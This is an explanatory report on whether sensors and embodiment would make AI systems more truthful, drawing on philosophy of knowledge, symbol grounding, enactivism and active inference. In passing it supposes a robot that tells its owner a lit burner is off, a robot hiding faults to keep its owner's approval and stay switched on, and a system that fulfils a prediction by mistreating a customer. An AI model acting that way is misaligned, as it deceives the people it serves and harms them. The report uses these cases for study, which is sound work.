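# Would embodiment and sensor access make AI systems more truthful?

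## What it means for an AI system to be truthful, and what senses and bodies could add

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a question or an instruction. Some of their answers are false, and a false answer usually reads as smoothly as a true one. Early models learned only from written text, which may explain such errors, since a program that has never seen a stove or touched a hot one can rely only on what people have written about stoves. If so, the remedy would be sensor access, meaning input from cameras, microphones or instruments, or embodiment, meaning a body (physical or simulated) whose actions change what the system senses next.

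Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about why AI systems fall short of being truthful. Some hold that a system cannot track the truth until it can perceive the world and act in it. Others reply that text already connects a model to the world, since people who observed and measured the world wrote much of it. Still others blame the way developers train and grade models, which adding a camera would not change. The disagreement arises partly because "truthful" covers several properties, which a camera would affect differently.

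### Truthful, honest, calibrated

This section relies mainly on the distinction between truthfulness and honesty in *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal by Owain Evans and colleagues for standards that would limit the harm from AI falsehoods. In a call for research that builds on the paper, Evans defines a system as truthful to the degree that it avoids stating falsehoods, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. A system can be one without the other. For example, a system that believes the Earth is flat is honest but wrong if it says so, and truthful on that point but dishonest if it answers "round" because that answer scores better on science quizzes.

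The word "belief" is hard to apply to a program. Evans gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. If it can predict that a scientist would answer yes to a question and a layperson would answer no, does it know that the answer is yes? A more cautious wording replaces "belief" with whatever the system's internal states represent as true, which researchers can at least look for.

A camera can change what an AI system represents about a kitchen, but it doesn't make the system report what it represents. Suppose a household robot detects a lit burner but tells its owner that everything is off, perhaps because the owner has just insisted that it is. A better camera would not fix this problem, because the robot is failing to be honest about what it has already detected.

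A system can also be truthful in Evans's sense by declining every question, since it then never states a falsehood. Evaluators therefore need separate measures of how much a system gets right and how readily it admits ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the company launched in October 2026, has a score for each. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

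A net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Fable 5.1's net score of 46 implies that it got about 68% right and 22% wrong, so it gave a wrong answer to roughly two-thirds of the questions it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, must have got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also several times as many wrong ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess partly because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only help.

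A system can also be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) traces the idea to a weather forecaster whom A. P. Dawid described in 1982. If it rains on 70% of the days when the forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is calibrated, even though the other 30% stay dry. A calibrated system can therefore be wrong often, as long as it signals its doubt.

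A confidence figure also needs an answer to refer to. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) instructed fourteen models to report zero confidence whenever they gave no substantive answer. The models complied in between 6.9% and 79.6% of such cases. Some reported figures like 0.95, plausibly to express confidence that declining was right. The study therefore measures calibration only on substantive answers.

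Researchers use the term "honesty" inconsistently. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), for example, counts admitting the limits of one's knowledge as part of honesty. Treating honesty and admitting those limits as separate makes it easier to see which of them a sensor would change.

### Tracking the truth

None of these properties quite captures the complaint that a text-only model, even when it is right, is right by luck. Philosophers have a sharper tool for that. Robert Nozick, in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), an abridgement of work he published in 1981, asks what has to connect a belief to a fact before the belief counts as knowledge. He gives four conditions for a person S and a statement p:

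1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe it. In symbols: not-p → not-(S believes that p).
4. If p were true, S would believe it. In symbols: p → (S believes that p).

The arrow means "if this were so, that would be so". It covers only situations close to the actual one. Nozick says that a true belief "tracks the truth" when it meets conditions 3 and 4.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls condition 3 variance and condition 4 adherence, and gives an example of each failing. Smith reads in her tea leaves that the cat is on the mat, and it is. Variance fails because she would have believed this wherever the cat was. In the example for adherence, Jones believes that it is Friday whenever Johnson wears a green shirt. If Johnson had worn red on a Friday, Jones would not have believed it was Friday, so adherence fails.

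What can be established by eye or by camera depends partly on which lookalikes are nearby. Nozick discusses the case of Henry, who drives through the countryside and identifies a barn by sight. If the region is full of papier-mâché barns, Henry would have believed the same thing in front of a fake, so he does not know that he is looking at a barn. If the fakes are all in another country, he may well know it, even though his eyesight is no better.

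Critics have found cases that variance does not fit well. In Ernest Sosa's example, someone drops a bag down a rubbish chute and believes that it will land in the basement. The person would believe this even if the bag were not going to land there, yet the belief seems to be knowledge. Sosa prefers a condition called safety, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false.

A theory of knowledge has to settle that dispute, but a looser definition is enough for comparing machines. In this report, a system is truth-tracking if its statements would change if the facts they describe were different. This definition keeps the variance condition but applies it to statements instead of beliefs, and it makes no claim about what knowledge is. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) uses the term even more loosely, to mean patterned support for getting things right, and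 distinguishes this from Nozick's account.

Even the loose version requires more than accuracy. Most stoves are off most of the time, so a program that always answers "off" when asked about a stove will usually be right, even though its answers don't depend on whether the stove is on.

### How text, pictures and measurements reach a model

A text-only model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers split a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a model of which sequences of tokens are likely. In post-training, developers adjust the model further using example answers, human ratings or automatic checks. The numbers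 normally stay fixed after release. Pretraining rewards likely continuations, so it favours true sentences only where they are also the likelier ones. Post-training can also reward true answers, to the extent that the raters and checks can recognise them.

A vision-language model adds two parts to a language model. *Sight Beyond Text* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard design. An encoder, a separate network already trained on captioned pictures, divides the image into patches and turns them into lists of numbers. A connector, in this case a single linear layer, converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes picture and word tokens together and writes text. Tu and colleagues first trained the connector alone on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, then trained both the connector and the language model on 80,000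 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning tasks about images.

In this design, a picture is additional context for a program that predicts text. The program may give the picture great weight or very little relative to its language prior, meaning the predictions it would make from patterns in its training text alone.

Tool calls also work through text. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search query or a command to read a thermometer. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues writing from there. This helps only if the model chose a suitable tool and uses the result.

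A robot built on a vision-language model adds a feedback loop. The model takes in camera frames, the instruction and often readings from the joints. Either the language model outputs motor commands as coded tokens, or a smaller control network attached to it produces them. When the motors move, the scene changes, and the model receives new frames.

### The stove and the author

These mechanisms allow several kinds of access to the world, which differ in what reaches the model and when.

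| Kind of access | What reaches the model | When |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Sentences that people wrote | During training, plus whatever the user types |
| Images in training only | Pictures paired with text | During training; the model then answers without pictures |
| Images while answering | A photograph or camera frame of the case in question | At the time of the question |
| Search and records | Documents, logs and databases | At the time of the question, though the record may be old |
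| Measuring instruments | A reading from a calibrated device | At the time of the question |
| Action with feedback | What the sensors register after the system has done something | Repeatedly, during the task |

If a user asks a text-only model "Is the stove in my kitchen on?", the right answer is that it can't tell, perhaps with advice on how to check. The model may know a good deal about stoves, but its training text contains nothing about this kitchen this evening. It lacks a live route, which is a path by which a fact about the present can change what the system says now. This is different from the accuracy it inherits from corrections people made to the text before training. The user can provide a live route by acting as the sensor and typing "there's a blue flame".

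Training on images may improve a model's representation of what a lit burner looks like, but it still gives the model no information about this particular burner.

A camera above the stove lets the system check whether the stove is on now, though not in every case. A gas flame is easy to see, but an electric plate on a low setting can look the same hot as cold, and the system then has to go by the position of the knob. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes factuality errors, which conflict with the facts, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the material supplied. A model that answers "off" while the live picture shows a flame makes both errors. If it answers "off" from an hour-old picture of a cold stove, it is faithful to its input but may be wrong about the stove's current state.

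Web search is little help here, since no web page covers this stove. A smart-home log might help if it holds an entry such as "burner on, 18:04", but that entry stays the same if someone later turns the burner off by hand. Reynolds lists this as a typical failure of retrieval, in which the system fetches a record that describes the wrong time.

An instrument comes closest to showing directly whether the stove is on. A current sensor on the stove's circuit or a thermometer on the plate can detect heating that a camera would miss, though the thermometer also responds to a plate that is off and still cooling. Reynolds treats calibrated measurement separately from vision for this sort of reason, and expects image input to help with perceptual tasks but not to improve measurement in general. Pointing a camera at a dial is a poor substitute for an electronic reading. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index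 Report 2026*, published in April, the best model on the ClockBench test read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

Unlike the other arrangements, a robot can physically intervene to check a claim. It can move the pan that blocks its view, or turn the stove's knob to "off" and watch whether the current falls. If the current falls, the stove was on, but the test has now turned it off, so the system has to update its answer.

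Sensors would help little with a question like "When was this author born?" The birth happened decades ago, so no camera can observe it, and a photograph of the author gives a rough age at best. A robot could travel to the registry office, but it would only read a record there that a search might have found sooner. For a well-known author, a text-only model may do perfectly well. Its answer even tracks the truth in the loose sense, because if the author had been born in another year, the biographies, and therefore the training text, would have given that year.

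Kalai and colleagues report an example of this failure with a less famous person. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. These answers were hallucinations, confident statements that neither the facts nor the input supported. The model could have avoided them by consulting a record of his birthday or saying "I don't know". Evans's example of the opposite kind of question is the current weather in London, which no model can reliably answer from training alone. Evans lists camera feeds, along with search engines and databases, as outside resources that a truthful system might use.

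Two claims about sensing and truthfulness are easily confused. The general claim is that sensory training makes a model more truthful on all subjects, including ones it cannot sense, such as a person's birthday, and even in a conversation with no camera. Tu and colleagues ran an early test of a version of this claim. They trained language models on pictures, removed the image encoder and connector, and reported that some of the models then did better on text-only questions about common misconceptions. The particular claim is that live sensing makes a model's statements about the sensed thing more accurate, which does not imply greater accuracy about anything else. Either claim could be true without the other, and they require different experiments. A researcher can test the general claim by removing the camera and asking about something else, and the particular claim by leaving the camera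 on, lighting a stove burner, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

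## The case that words need senses to be about anything

The oldest argument for giving machines senses is about meaning, and it applies to truth only with a further step. If the words a computer handles are not about anything for the computer, it is hard to see how it could be right about the things people use those words to discuss. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the argument its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990).

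### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad was criticizing the theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules, as in a conventional computer program. The rules depend only on the shapes of the symbols, so a program can turn one string into another without using what either string means, even if a person reads both as statements about horses.

Suppose someone has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every word she looks up leads only to more Chinese characters. Harnad gives two versions of her task. If Chinese is her second language, the task is very hard but perhaps possible, since people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by relying on a first language and their knowledge of the world. If Chinese is to be her first language, she has nothing to rely on, just like a purely symbolic program, and Harnad thinks she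 cannot succeed.

The argument runs as follows:

1. A symbol system manipulates symbols by their shapes alone.
2. Defining a symbol by means of other symbols supplies only more shapes.
3. So if symbols get their meaning only from other symbols, none of them means anything, except to an outside reader who already knows the language.
4. Human thoughts mean something without an outside reader.
5. So human thinking cannot consist of symbol manipulation alone, and some symbols must connect to things in another way.

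Defenders of the symbolic theory, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, replied that the symbols get their meaning once the system connects to the world "in the right way". Harnad thinks this hides most of the difficulty, because working out which things in a scene count as horses is a large part of what a mind does, and plugging a camera into a finished symbol system doesn't do that work.

Harnad's own remedy builds meaning up from the senses in three layers. The lowest holds iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that things cast on the senses, such as the shapes of horses on the retina. By comparing these copies, an animal or a machine can tell two horses apart, but it can't yet recognise either as a horse, because the copies are too numerous and blend into one another. For that it needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish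 horses from whatever the learner might confuse with them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could find those features by trying out names and receiving feedback.

Words for such categories can then be combined to define new ones. If a learner can already recognise horses and stripes, the description "zebra = horse & stripes" is enough for her to identify a zebra the first time she sees one. The word "zebra" is then grounded through "horse" and "stripes".

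Today's language models are neural networks, which Harnad did not count as symbol systems in 1990 and even proposed as part of the solution to the grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that his argument, as he stated it, applies only to symbolic AI. But a text-only model still resembles the dictionary learner in one important respect, because it learns only from words.

### Searle's room and the robot reply

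Harnad took his first example of the problem from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined carrying out a program by hand. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room and receives strings of Chinese characters. He follows rules for which characters to send back, and his replies are so good that Chinese speakers outside take them for a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program does nothing Searle doesn't do, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

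According to the robot reply, the program fails to understand only because it has no contact with the world. If the computer were inside a robot with cameras, microphones and arms, it could connect the characters to the things they name. Searle answered, as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarises it, that sense organs would supply "just more Chinese". The camera's output would reach him as further symbols, and he would process them by rule without knowing that they came from a camera.

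This is a fair description of a vision-language model, which receives pictures in the same format as words. If Searle is right, a camera adds nothing to such a model's understanding.

Harnad draws a different conclusion about robots. In *Language writ large* (2025), a dialogue with OpenAI's GPT-4, he points out that the room argument works only because a program stays the same whoever runs it. Searle can do all of a chatbot's work himself, but not all of a robot's, because turning light into signals and gripping a cup are physical processes that nobody can carry out by following rules on paper. So the argument does not rule out understanding in a robot whose language grew out of sensing and acting. A defender of Searle could answer that he might still do all the computation that follows sensing, which is nearly all of the processing in a robot built on a language model.

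### What a thousand grounded words would buy

Harnad's account of language models draws on his group's earlier study of dictionaries. The researchers treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps to define. They looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others by definition alone. If a dictionary explains "big" as the opposite of "small" and "small" as the opposite of "big", a reader who learns either word elsewhere can learn the other from its definition. The task is therefore to find the fewest words whose removal breaks every circle of definitions. The researchers found that about 1,000 words are enough. Many different sets of that size would work, all of them within a core that makes up roughly a tenth of the dictionary.

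Harnad warns against treating this as an account of how children learn. Lexicographers write for adults, and he thinks people ground far more words than the minimum, including names for many categories they can recognise before they can name them. Still, once enough words connect to things through the senses, descriptions can supply the rest. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, grounded enough words through touch, smell and movement to learn other words through language.

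A text-only model has all the words in the dictionary, but Harnad argues that it can't ground them even indirectly, through description, because description has to start from words that are already grounded and the model has none. He calls its words "parasitic" on the people who wrote its training text, just as a dictionary's words depend on its lexicographers. Harnad offers some hunches about why models still do so well. One is that regularities in what people do and don't say, visible only across an enormous body of text, may limit what a model produces.

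Harnad's concession that description can do so much doesn't undermine his claim about meaning, but it weakens the case that accuracy requires senses. He imagines a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them toxic. Alone, she has to learn by trial and error. If someone tells her which features distinguish the edible kinds, she can skip the trials, as long as she knows what the words for those features refer to. He stresses that the teacher needs no grounding and could be a textbook or GPT-4. Her survival then depends on whether the description is right, and so on how carefully people tested the mushrooms and whether their findings reached her intact.

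Harnad's account of the symbol grounding problem does not support fitting existing models with sensors. He argues that cameras, wheels and arms would not ground a language model, because grounding has to be built up from the senses, category by category. Connecting a camera to 1,000 labelled things would at best produce a toy. He would start with a robot that can sense and act in all the ways humans can, and bring in the language model only later, as its textbook. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio disagreed when Harnad presented these ideas at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. Bengio expected the methods behind language models to extend to sensing and eventually to movement.

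### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a related argument to language models. They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that they define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Language models train only on form, and Bender and Koller hold that nobody could learn meaning from form alone, however much of it there was.

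In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A deep-sea octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at spotting patterns but has never observed life on land. Eventually it can predict how one of the two would reply to the other, so it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. Small talk goes well. When the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus can reply acceptably with the kind of praise her friend used to give. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

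The bear makes the story vivid, but it brings in two handicaps at once. The octopus has never connected "bear" to a bear, and it has also never intercepted any advice about bears. Someone who had read a great deal about bears without meeting one might give a useful answer, and current models have read a great deal about bears. The failure in the story could therefore come from the thinness of the islanders' conversation. (Some philosophers go further and hold that the octopus's words refer to bears anyway, by way of the people it copied.)

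### What assertions can and cannot teach

Bender and Koller also considered a learner that sees only computer code and has to work out what the code does. One objection was that code often contains assertions, where a programmer states that two expressions have the same value, and that these might reveal what the code means. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) turned this objection into a mathematical question and answered it in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*.

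The setup is as favourable to the learner as possible. The learner can ask an oracle, a source that never errs, any finite number of questions about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It must then assign each expression an internal label. A second procedure, which cannot consult the oracle, has to decide from the labels and the context alone whether two expressions are equal. If this procedure can always do so, the learner "emulates" the language.

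The first theorem favors learning from text. It covers languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it validly occurs, as "2+2" does in simple arithmetic. To label "2+2", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals "2+2", and stops at the first that does, which might be "4". It stops at the same string for "3+1". Two expressions therefore receive the same label exactly when they are equal.

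The second theorem concerns languages in which an expression's value can change with its context, as a variable's value does in a program. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of very short programs. Each contains a visible number n and tests whether n is smaller than a hidden number M, which is fixed throughout the language and may be infinite. The learner has to work out when the expression for this test, "leq()", has the same value as "True".

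Suppose that it asks about n = 3, n = 10 and n = 100, and the oracle says "equal" each time. At least two possibilities remain:

| Visible number n | Value of leq() if M is 101 | Value of leq() if M is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | True | True |
| 10 | True | True |
| 100 | True | True |
| 101 | False | True |

The learner has received the same answers in both cases, so it assigns the same labels in both and must be wrong about n = 101 in one of them. If it also asks about 101, the same problem arises at 102. No finite number of questions removes the problem, so no learner can emulate every language in the family.

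This result is narrower than a proof that text cannot teach meaning. It requires the learner to make no errors, even on numbers too large for anyone to use. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, a learner could find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. They also say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they think a similar result likely holds there.

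The theorem also doesn't show that the learner lacks senses in particular. A learner that could read M off a dial would succeed, but one that only watched more programs run, even through a good camera, would just get more rows of the same table. Merrill and colleagues leave open what a second source of information, such as images, would add.

Their notion of understanding is also modest. The labels record that "2+2" and "4" go together, but nothing ties either expression to four apples. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), a follow-up, describes this as an inferential view of meaning, on which understanding a language means getting the relations between its expressions right. Merrill and colleagues accept that an ungrounded system lacks meaning if having it instead requires picking out things in the world.

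Their model assumes that an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, and this simplification matters more for truthfulness than either theorem. In English, the truth of "the stove is on" depends on the stove, and a learner could not work out whether it is on from any number of assertions about which phrases are equivalent. The learner has no way to check the stove's current state, and neither would a person who understood every word of the sentence but could not see the kitchen.

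### From "no meaning" to "no truth-tracking"

Showing that models lack meaning would not show how often their statements are false. Harnad comes close to linking the two when he concludes that language models have no means of connecting their propositions to "truth conditions", the circumstances under which those propositions would be true. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) make the link explicit in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, arguing that a model without grounding "cannot distinguish between statistically plausible patterns and genuinely true claims", and that hallucinations are therefore inevitable.

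The paper has a formal part and a philosophical part. The formal part uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the arrows between them, to compare two routes from a question to a set of statements about the world. On the human route, a suitably idealised person consults reliable documents and interprets them. On the artificial route, the person prompts a language model and interprets its output. For a person in situation h, the answer is free of hallucination if

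P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every statement on the model's side also appears on the human side. If the question is what photosynthesis needs, and the human set contains light, carbon dioxide and water, then "light and carbon dioxide" passes, though it is incomplete. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" fails.

The philosophical part contains the argument, made in prose, that a model without grounding cannot track truth. A human author who writes that snow is white has usually seen snow. A model encounters only what people have written, so it learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital. "Paris" and "Berlin" are only tokens to it. If its training or the prompt favoured "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin", it would have no way to notice the mistake.

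The formal part gives this conclusion little support. It compares two ways of using text, with a person who reads documents as the human benchmark, and neither involves looking at the world. Floridi and colleagues include an arrow for direct human experience but state that it plays no part in their analysis of hallucinations. Their test also isn't a test of truth. If Klarna's customer-service chatbot gives correct advice on writing Python code, they count the advice as a failure because the company's documents don't contain it, whereas a false answer would pass if a person using the documents would also reach it.

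Their definition allows a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A refusal produces an empty set of statements, which always passes. A program that looks up answers in a carefully checked table and declines every question the table doesn't cover would therefore never hallucinate by this definition, even though it would have no more grounding than a dictionary. So a system that lacks grounding hallucinates only if it also gives answers that its information doesn't support.

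A lack of grounding also explains poorly which answers go wrong. A text-only model has observed neither Paris nor Adam Kalai's birth, yet it gets the capital of France right, while DeepSeek-V3 got Kalai's birthday wrong. Floridi and colleagues say that models succeed where the training text holds enough consistent and accurate examples. That is plausible, but it means the difference comes from the coverage and quality of the text, since grounding is missing in both cases.

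Searle's room directly tests whether tracking the truth requires understanding. Suppose a camera above a stove sends the room a stream of numerals, and the rulebook is a good one. Searle sends out the characters for "the burner is on" when the burner is lit, and different characters when it is off. He understands neither the numerals nor his own replies, but the replies still change with the stove, and truth-tracking requires only that. A mercury thermometer tracks temperature in the same way without using any symbols. Someone outside has to read the characters or the scale, so people supply the meaning, but the device itself produces the correlation with the stove or the temperature.

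Floridi and colleagues deny that images would solve the problem. They count photographs, sensor readings and search results, like text, as content that people have already made meaningful. On this view, a vision-language model would learn only how one set of representations goes with another. This classification fits a live camera poorly. They define content as text that people have written, and nobody wrote the frame that shows a lit burner. Somebody chose where to mount the camera, but the flame determined the pixels. They also object that a model or robot processes digital data and does not experience seeing, though they call it an open question whether richer contact with the world could one day amount to grounding. The lack of experience may well matter for meaning, but Searle's stove reports would be correct without any experience of the flame.

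Their Eiffel Tower example suggests a better argument. They write that the model has no independent access to the geography of Paris to check its output against. This is true of a text-only model working alone, and it can affect accuracy. If most of the training text repeated the same error about a plastic's melting point, the model would have no second source of evidence to check it against. A thermometer would provide one. Read this way, the argument favours sensors, provided that the model takes their readings into account.

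Understanding doesn't guarantee truth, either. Harnad's castaway learns only enough features to tell apart the edible and toxic mushrooms she has come across so far. A toxic kind from the far side of the island might have every feature she uses to identify edible ones. She would then say "this one is edible" and be wrong, even though she understood each word and believed what she said.

The argument from meaning is stronger when applied to honesty. A thermometer can be accurate, but nobody would call it honest, because it doesn't take anything to be true. Floridi and colleagues think language models are similar and cannot literally lie. If they are right, calling a text-only model "honest" is at best a figure of speech. The household robot that misreports a lit burner is a harder case for this view, because the robot has an internal state that varies with the burner and conflicts with its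 statement. Researchers can look for that conflict without first settling whether the internal state means anything to the robot.

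## The case that knowing the world requires acting in it

Some philosophers think organisms know their surroundings because they have to stay alive in them. A thermometer can register that a stove is hot, but it doesn't depend on the stove and would carry on in the same way if every reading were wrong. On this view, that is why the thermometer knows nothing, and better readings would not help. Neuroscientists and AI engineers have come to value action for more practical reasons. An agent that tries things out can learn what causes what, and it has a chance to find out that it was wrong.

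### A body with something at stake

The philosophical version, enactivism, takes its name from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. They argued that what an organism can perceive depends on what its body can do and on its history of moving and sensing. They rejected the view that the mind builds an inner copy of a world already laid out in front of it. Ezequiel Di Paolo and others later developed the biological side of the idea. A living thing must keep acting to stay alive, so some of the things around it are good or bad for it. Enactivists call telling these apart, and acting accordingly, "sense-making".

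Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, use this tradition to ask whether language models are agents. Their model case is a bacterium swimming toward sugar. The bacterium's metabolism produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Sugar keeps this process going and poison breaks it down, so sugar is good for the bacterium whether or not anyone is there to say so. The bacterium meets three conditions for agency, which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and a colleague had set out in 2009 after reviewing existing definitions:

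- **Individuality:** the system produces or sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its environment.
- **Normativity:** the system's need to keep itself going determines what counts as success or failure for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of what it does, rather than something its surroundings push about.

ChatGPT lacks individuality, they argue, because people build it and keep it running. It lacks normativity because its developers chose the loss function, the measure of error that defines success during training. It partly meets the asymmetry condition. It waits for a prompt, but its output then becomes part of its input, and software that adds memory and planning lets it steer itself for longer.

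None of this strictly requires a metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros think that a self-sustaining network of habits can also have its own norms, as when someone who identifies as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right. A machine might therefore have its own norms one day, but adding a camera would not be enough. They write that image input turns the library into a "media-library". The model analyses a picture that someone gives it, but it doesn't look around, and nothing in the picture is good or bad for it.

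Mounting the camera on a robot would let the system look around and change what it sees next, which is all engineers require for embodiment. Enactivists would still object that the stove doesn't matter to the robot, because only the owner loses anything if the kitchen burns down.

Barandiaran and Almendros offer one sign that a machine with something at stake might be more truthful. ChatGPT, they say, can often find errors in its earlier answers when a user asks, but never does so unprompted. They also report that developers now build self-checking into "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. This weakens their point, because if training can teach a model to check its answers, the model doesn't need stakes to learn to do so.

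*Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) describes a different symptom, which it calls a lack of friction. A friend who has listened to the same complaint ten times gets tired of it, or starts to doubt your version. A chatbot can keep the same tone indefinitely, and users can set it to agree with them. It does contradict people where the training text is clear, such as on whether the Earth is flat, but it has no point of view of its own from which to object.

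Having interests of one's own affects honesty more than accuracy. Someone with such interests can stand up to you, but can also lie to protect them. Unlike a thermometer, a robot that needed its owner's approval to stay switched on would have a motive to keep quiet about burnt soup.

### Error without correspondence

A more basic obstacle to using enactivism as a theory of truthful machines is that many enactivists reject truth as correspondence, the idea that a statement is true if it matches how things are independently of the speaker. They can still describe some behavior as error. For example, some bacteria swim toward chemicals they can't digest, and an enactivist can call this a mistake because it does nothing to keep the bacteria alive. But "the stove is off" is false if the plate is heating, regardless of who benefits from saying it. We can't tell from a theory that measures success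 by survival whether a machine built to its specifications would make fewer such false statements.

Some enactivists accept the ordinary notion of truth. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that basic perceiving and acting have no content that could be true or false, and that such content arrives with language and the social practices around it. If so, a speaker becomes answerable to the facts by taking part in those practices, not just by having a body. Cuffari and colleagues would deny that a language model takes part, because their theory requires each party to be autonomous for people to make sense of things together.

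The dispute is about what it takes to know something, but a source can be reliable without knowing anything. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", and some libraries are very accurate even though they also have nothing at stake.

### Settling what causes what

In active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the role of action bears more directly on accuracy. According to the theory, an organism predicts what it will sense next using a generative model, an internal model of how things in the world produce its sensations. When a prediction fails, the organism can revise the model or act to make its sensations match the prediction. *Representation Wars* compares the brain to a scientist inferring the causal structure of its own relation to the world.

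Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Friston applied the theory to generative AI in 2024. They argue that an agent's understanding of a cup begins with predictions about what will happen if it reaches for the cup, grips it or tips it over, and that the word "cup" gets its meaning from those predictions. A language model instead learns which words tend to appear near "cup". *Shared worlds, shared minds*, which cites their argument, adds that such models can't choose what they attend to, read or ignore, so they can't direct their own learning.

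Being able to choose matters because watching can't answer some causal questions, however long it goes on. Suppose a kitchen has an extractor fan and a wall light, each with its own switch. A robot's camera shows that the fan and light are always on or off together, but it can't see which switch the owner presses. The fan's switch may also control the light, or the light's switch may also control the fan. The owner asks, "If I switch off the light, will the fan stop?"

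| | Fan-first | Light-first |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings with both on | 30% | 30% |
| Evenings with both off | 70% | 70% |
| Evenings with only one on | 0% | 0% |
| Robot presses the light's switch while both are on | Fan keeps running | Fan stops |

If the robot starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, it will still think so after watching for a thousand evenings, because each evening is as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. It can tell which is true by pressing the light's switch once. Statisticians write "do(light off)" when someone turns the light off from outside, rather than just finding it off. The probability that the fan is running, given that the light is off, is 0 under both hypotheses. Given do(light off) while both are on, it is 1 under fan-first and 0 under light-first.

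Active inference includes a rule for deciding when to press the switch. The agent scores each possible action by its expected free energy, G, and picks the action with the lowest score. In simplified form,

G(action) = −(expected gain in information) − (expected value of the results).

Watching for another evening would tell the robot nothing about the wiring, but pressing the switch would give it one bit of information, the amount needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. So the robot presses the switch unless the owner would strongly object.

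The example is deliberately simple. If a hidden timer might be controlling both devices, pressing the light's switch would not be enough, because the fan would keep running under either the timer or fan-first. The robot would have to try the fan's switch too. But the robot doesn't have to press the switches itself. It could learn the answer from a camera that showed which switch the owner used, or from a wiring diagram. Similarly, a drug trial is an intervention, but most doctors learn its result by reading. The argument therefore shows that someone has to intervene, but the speaker can often rely on somebody else's report.

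*Perception as self-organizing interaction* claims more broadly that predictive models without bodies remain underconstrained and lean heavily on what they learned from static data. The fan example supports this claim for facts that nobody has tested and written down, such as the wiring of one particular kitchen, but not for the many causal facts that people have already recorded.

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, 2023) concluded that language models fit the theory of active inference except that they lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results, and that developers might soon close that loop. The paper listed a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world among the possible consequences. A system with this drive could make a false claim true instead of correcting it. This is fairly harmless when a robot that has wrongly said the stove is off then turns it off, but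 a system that has predicted that a customer will leave could fulfill the prediction by treating the customer badly.

*The Problem of Meaning* tries to join active inference to enactivism by suggesting that the drive to minimise expected free energy could serve as an artificial agent's own norm. It also considers the objection that such an agent might model autonomy without having any, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. The kitchen robot's accuracy doesn't depend on the answer, because it finds out how the fan works whether it has autonomy or only models it.

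### Rewards that no rater hands out

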